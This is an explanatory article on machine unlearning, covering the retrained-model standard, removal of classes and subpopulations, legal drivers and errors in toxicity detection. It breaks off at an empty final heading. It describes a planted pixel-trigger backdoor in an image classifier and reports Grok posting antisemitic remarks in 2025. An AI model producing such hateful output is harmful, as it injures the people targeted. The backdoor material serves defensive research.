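# Unlearning whole classes and subpopulations of data: toxic language and harmful biases in trained models

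## Deleting a record, a class or a subpopulation from a trained model

Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that chosen data no longer shapes its behaviour. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work was motivated by privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. A company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Developers now also want to remove whole categories of data, such as every picture of one kind of object or every insulting comment in a body of text. The problem is easiest to see in an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list.

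### Why deleting the file leaves its effect

A neural network consists of weights, often millions of numbers, and does not store its training pictures as separate records that someone could delete. To set the weights, the training program draws a small batch of examples, perhaps 32, and compares the network's answers with the correct labels. It then computes which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves it a small step that way, and repeats the process with the next batch. By the end, every weight combines the effects of many examples, and deleting a picture from the disk does not change the weights.

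*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why it is so hard to compute the picture's contribution and subtract it. Each training step starts from the weights left by earlier steps, so a picture used early on affects every later step, including steps that use other pictures. Training is also random. The batches come in a different order each time, and two runs on identical data end in different weights. There is also no efficient way to measure how one example changed the weights of a deep network. A developer who saved the weights just before the picture entered training can go back to that copy. Otherwise, the convincing remedy is to retrain from scratch without the picture.

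### The retrained model as the standard

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, but it is the standard against which unlearning methods are judged. The forget set contains the examples that the unlearning method is given to remove. The retain set contains the training examples whose effect the developer wants to keep, normally all the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it represents the model that would have existed if the forget set had never been included. An unlearning method does well to the extent that it produces something like the retrained model with a fraction of the compute.

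Since training is random, there is no single retrained model to match. The formal definition therefore compares two distributions of models: the ones that retraining might produce and the ones that unlearning might produce. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual version, which goes back to Seth Neel and colleagues in 2021. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, D∖S for the retain set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Then U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every collection R of possible finished models, both of these hold:

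Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

For any property a finished model might have, such as labeling picture 17 a cat with more than 90% confidence, retraining and unlearning must be nearly equally likely to produce a model with that property. Neither probability may exceed e^ε times the other plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and 20% of retrained models have the property, then between about 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must have it. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions of models are identical, and no observer, however skilled, could tell from the weights which procedure had produced a model.

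The inequalities come from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can influence the model. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that a differentially private model still needs unlearning, because it takes a small contribution from each record (otherwise it could learn nothing) and their standard requires a contribution of zero. Triantafillou and colleagues hold that, under the approximate definition, such a model already qualifies as unlearned for a single record and should be left unchanged when a deletion is requested. The guarantee weakens quickly as more records are removed, because the standard bound for k records replaces ε with kε. At ε = 0.1, removing a class of 5,000 pictures gives an exponent of 500, and the permitted factor of e^500 is too large to rule anything out.

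*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) always compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. It treats (ε, δ) as only one of several ways to measure how close the two models are, and it allows the comparison to cover their outputs as well as their weights.

Exact methods achieve ε = δ = 0. Retraining from scratch does so by construction, and Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the data into separate shards, training one network on each, and combining their predictions by vote. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020) gives the example of a million records in ten shards, where deleting one record means retraining one network on 99,999 records rather than a single large network on 999,999. With saved checkpoints inside each shard, the scheme was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping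 records. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, though starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Approximate methods adjust the finished weights, for instance by further training, as in the SCRUB method of Kurmanji and colleagues. They need much less computation, but their ε and δ are generally not known, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) notes. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), proofs exist for simple models and for special training conditions, while most current work tests by experiment whether a method meets the definition.

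Sharding also works far better for small requests than for large ones. The speed-up disappears once the number of requests passes about three times the number of shards. If a class of 5,000 pictures were scattered at random over twenty shards, each shard would hold about 250 of them, and all twenty networks would have to be retrained. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe retraining large language models as often impractical, so researchers tend to have no retrained model to compare an unlearned one against.

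### What a request can name

The smallest unit of removal is one record, such as a photograph or a row in a hospital's table. The next is one person's records. Privacy law is concerned with this unit, so Bourtoule and colleagues allow a user's data to be a single element or a set. The difference between one record and several matters because a model can learn something from fifty photographs of the same face that it could not learn from any one of them.

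A labelled class consists of every example that carries one label, so a program can select the forget set without any judgement, for instance by taking every row marked "cat". *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) defines class unlearning as the removal of such a class. It argues that this is a different problem from removing a random sample, because the model must retain no signal of the class afterwards.

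The examples in an unlabelled subpopulation share a property that no label records. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) creates such a case by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, into five broader ones and training a model on those five. The task is then to remove automobiles, which no longer have their own label. Toxic comments and the text behind a social bias are usually unlabelled subpopulations too. Nobody has marked all of them, so a classifier or a team of annotators has to search for them and will miss some. Removing the listed examples is therefore different from removing everything of the kind, and Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "untraining" for removing the effect of the listed examples only.

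Subpopulations also closely resemble other data that the developer wants the model to retain. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), the forget set is "aquarium fish", one of five kinds of fish in a dataset of 100 classes. Several methods that forgot aquarium fish almost completely also lost accuracy on the other four kinds.

A behaviour is the broadest target. It differs from the others because the request describes what the model should stop doing and may not point to any data. Yoon and colleagues take the example of help with making bombs. Whether the model should refuse only step-by-step instructions or relevant chemistry as well is a policy decision, and inspecting the training set will not settle it. Liu and colleagues describe a milder case, in which researchers wanted a model to stop producing Harry Potter material whether it had learned it from the books,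 blog posts or news articles. The retrained-model standard needs a set of examples to leave out, but there may be no natural set for a capability that thousands of unrelated examples support (such as detecting edges in pictures, an example from Triantafillou and colleagues).

### Removing some cats, and removing all of them

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 for each of its ten classes. Suppose a photographer withdraws permission for 50 of the cat pictures, and the model is retrained without them. It can still learn what cats look like from the other 4,950, so it will most likely classify any one of the missing 50 as a cat, just as it would a new photograph of a cat.

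*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports an experiment close to this one, except that the removed pictures came from all ten classes. The retrained networks classified the removed pictures about as accurately as the test pictures, since they had been trained on neither. Networks retrained without a random tenth of the training pictures correctly labelled 94.49% of the removed pictures and 94.33% of the test pictures. With half the training set removed, the figures were 92.09% and 91.85%.

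So a method that pushes accuracy on the photographer's 50 cats down to zero has overshot badly. It must teach the model that these particular cats are not cats, and that error tends to spread to other pictures. Gradient ascent, one of the methods in the same dissertation, runs training in reverse to increase errors on the forget set. When it was applied to the random tenth without access to the retain set, accuracy fell to 4.77% on the forget set, 5.07% on the retained pictures and 5.09% on the test pictures, all worse than guessing among ten labels. Even a smaller overshoot can defeat the purpose of a privacy request. If a model fails on exactly those 50 ordinary cats, an outsider may be able to identify them with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data.

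If the request covers all 5,000 cats, the retrained model is trained on no pictures labelled "cat". Every training step pushes it to put probability on other labels, so it learns not to answer "cat". In *Deep Unlearning* (2023), networks retrained without one CIFAR-10 class scored 0% on that class, whichever of the ten it was. Their average accuracy on the other nine classes was 94.81%, against 94.89% for the original networks. The right target for an unlearning method here is therefore 0%, and a method that left the model recognising even a third of cats would have failed.

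The classifier must still give every cat picture some label. The retrained model in *Deep Unlearning* called many of them dogs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues similarly found that a model trained without automobiles mostly labelled them as trucks. This is why a score of zero is necessary but doesn't prove much. A developer could reach it in seconds by adding a large negative number to the "cat" output, a trick that *Deep Unlearning* mentions, and everything the network had learned about cats would stay in its weights.

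Some awkward cases fall between a handful of typical cats and the whole class. One of the photographer's 50 pictures might show the only hairless cat in the collection. Triantafillou and colleagues sort such cases using Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model labels an example correctly when it trained on that example, minus the probability when it did not. If 90% of models trained with the hairless cat label it correctly and only 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.7. Removing this picture should usually make the model fail on it, but the same request should leave the model's answers on the other 49 pictures unchanged.

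Removing a whole subpopulation from the training set does not necessarily reduce the retrained model's accuracy on it to zero. The result depends on whether the model can learn the same answer from the remaining data. For example, a model retrained without any black cats will probably still classify most black cats as cats, because tabbies and gingers look similar and have the same label.

### Comparing answers with KL divergence

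Two models can both score zero on cats and still treat cat pictures very differently. To see the difference one has to compare all the probabilities they assign, and the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It measures how badly Q predicts data that really come from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

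Suppose the original classifier, shown a certain cat, gives 90% to "cat", 5% to "dog" and 5% to all other labels together. A simple way to forget cats is to delete the 90% and scale up what remains, which leaves two outcomes, "dog" and "other", at 50% each. Suppose the retrained model gives 80% to "dog" and 20% to "other". Putting the retrained model in the place of P,

KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

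Identical probabilities would give zero. If the unlearned model had put only 1% on "dog", the result would be about 3.19 nats. With 0% it would be infinite, because Q would give no probability to an outcome that has 80% probability under P. The order of the distributions also matters, since swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.223.

These invented numbers illustrate a real pattern. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained models assign more probability to the most similar class than this kind of rescaling predicts. They use KL divergence, with the retrained model as P, to analyse how far a proposed set of answers is from the retrained model's.

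The formula applies to data as well as to a model's answers. Let P be the distribution of toxic comments and Q the distribution of the comments left in a training set after some deletions. A large KL(P‖Q) means the remaining comments are a poor guide to what toxic ones look like.

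## Why removal requests have widened

Papers on removing subpopulations tend to begin by claiming that requests to delete training data now cover whole categories, such as toxic language, as well as individual records. There are several real pressures to remove whole categories, and a few have the force of law. But the papers mostly support the claim by citing one another, and the main chain of citations ends at a set of experiments on image classifiers.

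### Where the claim comes from

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) write in *Distributional Unlearning* that the field started with individual samples and increasingly deals with entire subpopulations. Their examples were a GDPR demand covering several users' forum posts and a body of copyrighted web content. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, gives toxic language and biases as examples. The authors cite Kurmanji et al. (2024) for requests of this kind.

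*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) mainly argues that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the reason for the request. To remove a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set, because the model should never give those answers again. For a privacy request, they want the error to be only as high as that of a model retrained without that data. When a model has learned from wrong labels, the forget set holds the mislabelled examples, and success means that the model stops confusing the classes involved.

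In the test with wrong labels, the researchers took a small dataset with 100 training pictures per class and swapped the labels of 50 aeroplanes and 50 cars. The network trained on this data confused the two classes on an average of 92 out of 200 test pictures. A network retrained without the mislabelled pictures confused them on 18, and one treated with the researchers' SCRUB method confused them on 20.

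The privacy test shows how the aims can conflict. The forget set was 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, and the rest of the class stayed in the retain set. A membership inference attack on the original network was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After SCRUB raised the error on those 100 pictures, the attack was right 78% of the time, so the deleted pictures were easier to identify than before. Going back to an earlier checkpoint with a less extreme error reduced the figure to 59%, compared with 54% for retraining. On a second network design, SCRUB alone reduced the attack's accuracy from 71% to 54%.

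The paper by Kurmanji and colleagues is good evidence that people want unlearning for different reasons, but it doesn't show whether requests have grown. It lists removing data that may carry harmful biases as one thing unlearning could be used for, alongside removing outdated examples and outliers. Its bias test contained no social bias. On CIFAR-10, the test used a class of dog pictures, or 100 pictures from it, as a stand-in for whatever a developer might want gone. All the data were small images of objects or celebrities' faces, with no text. The main text gives no figure for how many requests anyone receives.

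Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) later repeated the claim, with the same citation, in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) use similar wording in *Learning What to Forget* but cite two other works, the review by Liu and colleagues and Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment. Neither of the cited works is a survey of removal requests.

Triantafillou and colleagues are more careful and write only of a wider range of "use cases" in research. But for toxic language and biases they cite Allouah and colleagues. Triantafillou also co-wrote the Kurmanji paper, so the chain of citations leads back to one of the people who started it. The list of use cases is still useful evidence of what researchers are trying to do. It includes removing backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model), copyrighted books, artistic styles, and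 knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Most of these are very different from one person asking a company to delete a photograph.

### What the law can order

Velli (2024), in a commentary on data protection and AI, notes that Article 17 of the GDPR gives individuals a right to erasure that covers data a company has processed unlawfully. Article 17 was written for databases, and it was unclear how it applied to trained models. The question became pressing in August 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts in question. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position.

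The EDPB's December 2024 opinion addressed, among other questions, what should happen to a model whose developer had processed personal data unlawfully. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the measures open to regulators. They can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase certain people's data or part of the dataset. In serious cases, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, another law firm's summary, adds that regulators might order retraining.

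Removal can target anything from one person's records to the entire model. Any such measure has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the company could retrain the model instead of deleting it. An unlearning method shown to work would presumably also make deletion harder to justify, because it would be a milder remedy.

A second incentive is that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful, unless the developer has properly anonymised the model first, according to slides from the EDPB (2025). If the same company trains and deploys the model and personal data remain in it, regulators decide case by case. A developer that could remove the personal data from the weights would have a much better legal position.

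Regulators may use these powers, but having them does not mean there is a working procedure for deleting data from a model's weights. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (October 2026) still treat deletion from a deployed model's weights as something people "may one day" be able to request, and they consider current methods unsuitable for large-scale use.

They also describe how people exercising their individual rights could together cause the removal of a subpopulation. In one invented example, a company trains a language model on novels by members of a romance writers' guild, and the members vote to all request deletion. Each request names one author's books, but together they cover most of what the model learned about the guild's style. Earlier requests may also lead to new ones. A person whose details did not show up in the original model may find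 that the updated model outputs them, and then ask for deletion too. In image experiments, Cianfarani and Cohen found that requesters who chose examples by their estimated value to the model reduced accuracy clearly more than random requests did. Most unlearning research tests random deletions, so it may understate the damage organised groups could do.

American cases have gone further, ending with orders to destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the photo storage company Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the retained photos and any model or algorithm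 developed even partly with users' biometric information.

The FTC had imposed a similar term on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019. It obtained similar terms from the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over data from children under 13, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. FTC orders normally run for twenty years, so the one against Everalbum still applies in 2026.

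Such orders require a company to delete models trained on the data as well as the data itself, so unlearning would not help it comply, however good the method. Everalbum could not have satisfied its order by making its network forget certain faces, because the order covered any model built using those faces.

Both the European powers and the American orders depend on how a company obtained or handled the data, not on whether the content is abusive. A regulator can order the erasure of an insulting forum post because the person who wrote it has rights over it, and could order the erasure of a harmless post, such as a recipe, for the same reason.

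The nearest European duty on bias is in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems the act classes as high-risk to examine their training data for likely biases and take measures against them. Providers can choose the measures, so one could comply by balancing the data before training, without changing a finished model.

### What developers withdraw by choice

The creators of the datasets made the best-known removals of offensive training data. ImageNet sorted its pictures into thousands of categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words, and 2,832 of these categories described people. In 2019 an art project by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen let visitors see which of these labels a classifier would give to their own photographs. Some were racist or misogynist insults. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including founders of ImageNet, reviewed the categories describing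 people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). They judged 1,593 to be unsafe and began removing them, along with about 600,000 pictures.

This removed subpopulations on a large scale, but it removed them from the dataset and had little effect on models already in use. Most ImageNet classifiers are trained on a smaller set of 1,000 categories, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

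80 Million Tiny Images had the same root problem. Its makers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used WordNet nouns as automatic search terms and had not checked the results by hand. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the labels included racial slurs. The makers withdrew the entire dataset that June and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They explained that they could not identify all the offensive images, because there were too many to inspect and people could not reliably recognise what was in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

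The withdrawal did not cover everything derived from the dataset. CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled selection from 80 Million Tiny Images, remains a standard test for unlearning methods, including in the ICLR 2026 paper by Allouah and colleagues. Its ten classes are animals and vehicles, so there's little reason to think it inherited the slurs. Still, once people have copied a dataset, drawn selections from it and trained models on it, its makers have no practical way to recall the results. The notice asked for copies to be deleted but did not mention models.

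### Problems found after release

Developers often discover toxic or biased behaviour only after releasing a model. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label. *Wired* found in 2018 that the app still would not label any picture as a gorilla, chimpanzee or monkey, and the *New York Times* found much the same in 2023. Blocking a label, like adding the large negative number to the "cat" output, suppresses an answer without changing what the network has learned.

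Chatbot developers have an even easier option, which is to change the instructions or software around the model. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Its developer, xAI, said the cause was outdated code that made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts, not the underlying language model, and removed the code. If that account is right, unlearning would have been the wrong remedy. A request to remove toxic behaviour may not correspond to any identifiable set of training examples.

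In both incidents the company was under public pressure and chose its own fix. Neither fix, as publicly explained, involved changing the training data or trying to unlearn anything. The incidents show why a developer might want to remove a whole kind of behaviour, and why it may settle for suppressing it.

Removal requests have widened in large part because retraining has become expensive. A developer who discovers bad data in a small classifier's training set can filter it out and train again overnight. According to Meta's documentation, training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of processor time, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips running continuously. Few companies would repeat such a run to remove one category of text, particularly if they expected to find another a month later.

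Pandey and Kulkarni point out that many of the faster unlearning methods need more computation as the number of examples to forget grows. Broad requests thus weaken those methods' main advantage over retraining, which has led some researchers to look for a smaller set of examples whose deletion would be enough.

### How many requests there are

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) provides the closest thing to a count of removal requests. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. It completed 739,248 of them at least in part and denied 12,728, responding in less than 72 hours on average.

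These requests concern the data of individual users, and OpenAI doesn't mention model weights. The requests arrive too quickly for a large model to be retrained for each one. At roughly 2,050 requests a day, about 164,000 more would have arrived during a single 80-day training run. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether even ordinary deletion requests are increasing.

Regulators have published less. When the EDPB issued its opinion, Dale Sunderland of the Irish Data Protection Commission referred to "many AI related complaints" but gave no number. A complaint about AI is also not necessarily a request to delete anything.

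The widening of removal requests is well documented in research aims and individual cases, but nobody appears to have published a count of requests to remove a class, a subpopulation or a behaviour from a trained model. Such requests are hard to count partly because most are never written down. A company can count the forms users submit to delete their accounts, but when a developer decides to stop its own model from producing slurs, no one outside the company would see that decision.

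## Stating what is to be forgotten

An unlearning method needs a forget set of actual examples, so a developer who wants a model to stop producing slurs first has to choose those examples. *GRACE* (2026) treats this choice as part of the problem, since a request may name only a behaviour or a handful of samples. The developer also has to decide whether the method should remove only the listed examples or everything like them.

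### The listed examples and everything like them

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, from learning, which means that the model also does better on new examples of the same kind. Untraining reverses the training on the forget set S, and its ideal result is a model retrained on D∖S. In their terms, the (ε, δ) definition given earlier is therefore a definition of untraining.

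Some researchers reserve "unlearning" for a larger aim than removing the influence of the examples supplied. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, S-full every example in D that shows a behaviour B, and S a representative part of S-full. An algorithm U unlearns B if U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable, in distribution, from A(D∖S-full). Only S is identified to U, but U has to produce a model like one trained without any of S-full. Since most researchers use "unlearning" for both aims, "full-subpopulation target" is a clearer name for this one. The two aims coincide if S contains every example of the behaviour.

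Otherwise the gap between them depends on how examples influence one another. The memorisation score from the hairless-cat example measures self-influence, which is how much training on an example changes the model's answer to that same example. Cross-influence measures the effect on a different one. For a training example i and another example j, with content x_j and label y_j, it is

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D without i].

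Suppose 81% of the models trained with one insult classify a second insult correctly, and 80% of the models trained without the first insult do. The cross-influence of the first insult on the second is then 0.01.

If the forget set has little influence of either sort, untraining doesn't change the model. If it has high self-influence and low cross-influence, the model fails on the forget set and nothing else changes. If both are high, the model also gets worse at other examples. The full-subpopulation target is stricter because, whatever the influence of the listed examples, the model must do no better on them than one that never trained on anything of the kind. Most insults resemble thousands of others, so removing one probably changes very little, even though together they taught the model to write insults.

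Suppose a training set of one million comments includes 10,000 toxic ones, and reviewers flag 2,000 of those. Perfect untraining gives the model that would have come from the other 998,000 comments, of which 8,000 are toxic. The toxic share of its training data has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, so the model will presumably still write insults. If the reviewers flagged at random, it should also treat the 2,000 deleted comments much like unseen ones, as with the photographer's 50 cats. A membership inference attack on those 2,000 could fail completely, which would be a good result for untraining, while the model kept everything it had learned from the other 8,000.

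The full-subpopulation target is a model trained on the 990,000 harmless comments alone. The developer can't train that model as a check, because nobody has a list of the missing 8,000.

### When reviewers find only part of the data

Researchers can get around this by planting the bad data themselves. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, turning a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and labeling all the altered pictures as the same class. A network trained on this data tends to put any picture with the white pixels into that class. The researchers then gave several unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the altered pictures, chosen at random, and measured how well the resulting networks classified new pictures with the white pixels.

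Retraining from scratch without the identified pictures did not remove the trigger, even when 80% of the 500 pictures had been identified. The remaining 100, about 0.2% of the data, were enough to keep it working. Methods that approximate retraining also did poorly. The exception was selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. It removed the trigger with only 50 of the 500 pictures identified, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points.

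In another test, Goel and colleagues labelled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. Retraining improved steadily as the list grew, but SSD did not help. They argue that a few weights connect the white pixels to the wrong label, so a method can find and shrink them, while the confusion between cats and dogs involves many weights that the network also needs for other things.

Toxic language is probably more like the cats and dogs. A slur is a fixed string of letters, a bit like the white pixels, but sarcasm and stereotypes have no common marker. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) also identifies the statistical regularity of the bad data as a key factor in how unlearning methods behave. Goel and colleagues made the task easier by using a random sample of the bad pictures, with no false alarms, as the identified set. Reviewers looking for toxic comments will tend to find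 the most obvious ones first, so their sample is unlikely to be random.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting can spread beyond the list. *PrivUn* (2026) removed personal details that a language model had learned from the Enron emails. With only 5% of the data in the forget set, one type of attack recovered less than 1% of the details, listed or unlisted. However, the paper describes this forgetting as shallow and found that deeper forgetting was limited for both groups. For untraining, this spread is an error, since a model retrained without the listed details would still have learned the unlisted ones. A developer aiming at the full-subpopulation target would want forgetting to spread as much as possible within the subpopulation.

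### Deleting data or setting a policy

Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and would use other names for methods that start from a rule about outputs, such as refusal, suppression or editing. Their other examples are as ambiguous as the one about bomb-making. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? If it must forget Stephen King, does that cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations?

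A model can also satisfy one kind of request and fail the other. Suppose a company trained its model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. If the model refuses to answer those particular problems, it complies with a rule against reproducing the solutions. But if the solutions made it better at mathematics in general and it has kept that improvement, their influence remains. Conversely, a model can match the retrained model perfectly and still repeat a deleted fact, if the fact also appears in the data that was kept.

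Yoon and colleagues accept that, when the only worry is what users can see, it is often enough for the model not to answer. This is not enough when the request is to remove the data's influence itself, and rephrased prompts or a little further training can often bring the hidden content back.

Someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a quoted insult or a reclaimed slur counts as toxic. Once that rule is written down, S-full is a definite set of comments, even if nobody can list them all. The full-subpopulation target therefore meets Yoon and colleagues' requirement of a retrained model as the standard, but not their requirement of a precisely specified forget set.

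One objection to the distinction Triantafillou and colleagues draw is that researchers already separate "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that removing a concept also means giving an algorithm specific examples, and that the same procedure might change nothing, remove one example's influence or remove the whole concept. The existing terms leave it unclear whether they refer to the procedure or the outcome.

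The other objection is that shared terms are unnecessary if each paper states its problem clearly. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that coordinating definitions across a large field is a lot of work, but expect it to make results easier to compare and methods easier to choose. This objection seems the stronger of the two, because a paper that names the retrained model it is trying to match gives the reader most of what matters, whichever term it uses.

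Their definition does not cover abilities like edge detection, which have no natural S-full. Even when a behaviour does have one, a partial list does not determine what the unwanted behaviour is. If all 2,000 flagged comments happen to be insults about football, the list does not show whether the method should forget insults, football or only insults about football.

### Finding the toxic text

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* starts with a set of unwanted examples that keyword filters, a classifier or human annotators have already identified. Researchers have measured the errors that all three make, and these errors are unevenly distributed.

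Keyword lists take the least work. C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, leaves out every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words. People first compiled the list to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

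The list also removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. These labels describe the language of a document, not the identity of its author. *Data Caricatures* (2025) confirms that the list disproportionately removes African American English, and shows that the dialect was already rare, at between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents in the training collections it examined. A developer who used this list to build a forget set would be training the model to forget a dialect along with the insults. The forget set would also miss every insult that contains none of the listed words.

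Human annotators can recognise an insult without a rude word in it, but their judgements depend on who they are and what they know about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews several studies of this by Maarten Sap and colleagues. Models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A forget set based on their labels would include harmless tweets and leave out some anti-Black ones.

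Classifiers learn from such labels and repeat the errors on a larger scale. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five sets of annotated tweets tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for Standard American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signs of African American English, which substantially lowered its false alarms with little loss of performance.

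Commercial classifiers have similar weaknesses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services in 2024 on collections of text that were half hateful or toxic and half harmless. On Civil Comments, a set of fairly long and explicit comments, Google's Perspective API flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones. On ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate speech without slurs, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Another Google service, the Natural Language API, missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Given 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it labelled 385 as toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

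Even the low error rates cause trouble when toxic text is rare in the training set. At its Civil Comments error rates, Perspective would find about 7,900 of the 10,000 toxic comments in the earlier example of a million comments. It would also flag 3.3% of the 990,000 harmless ones, or about 32,700. Four-fifths of the forget set would then be harmless text, much of it perhaps about minorities, and about 2,100 toxic comments would stay in the retain set. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more toxic comments. Real error rates will differ between corpora, but the arithmetic is similar whenever harmless text is a hundred times more common than toxic text.

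The data to forget can be hard to find even when the target is well defined. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a language model from reciting particular songs and books. Parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Other copies and quotations appeared in a Python program and a sandwich review. The researchers used a standard search tool to collect a forget set for 50 works at a time, then ran an unlearning method on six models. The number of passages the models could recite fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for works they were supposed to keep. When the researchers skipped the search and used the exact test passages, the models stopped reciting nearly all of the requested text, but they also lost much of the text they were supposed to keep.

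*Confess What You Know* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has actually memorised. One remedy is to start from the model instead of the text. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) used gradient ascent to make a trained model unlearn one of its training corpora, then measured how much worse it became at predicting toxic sentences. A large change suggests that the model had learned a lot about toxic language from that corpus. They repeated this for each of eight corpora and compared the estimates with the true effects, measured by retraining without each corpus in turn.

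The correlation between the estimates and the true effects on toxic text was about 0.42, while older methods scored between −0.12 and 0.21. This is an improvement, but the correlation is still too weak to justify deleting data based on the estimate alone. The model was also very small, with 125 million weights. As tested, the method attributes influence to a whole corpus. The two corpora with the most influence on toxic text were Pile-CC, which contains web pages, and BookCorpus, which contains books, and most of the text in both is presumably harmless.

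### Biases without biased documents

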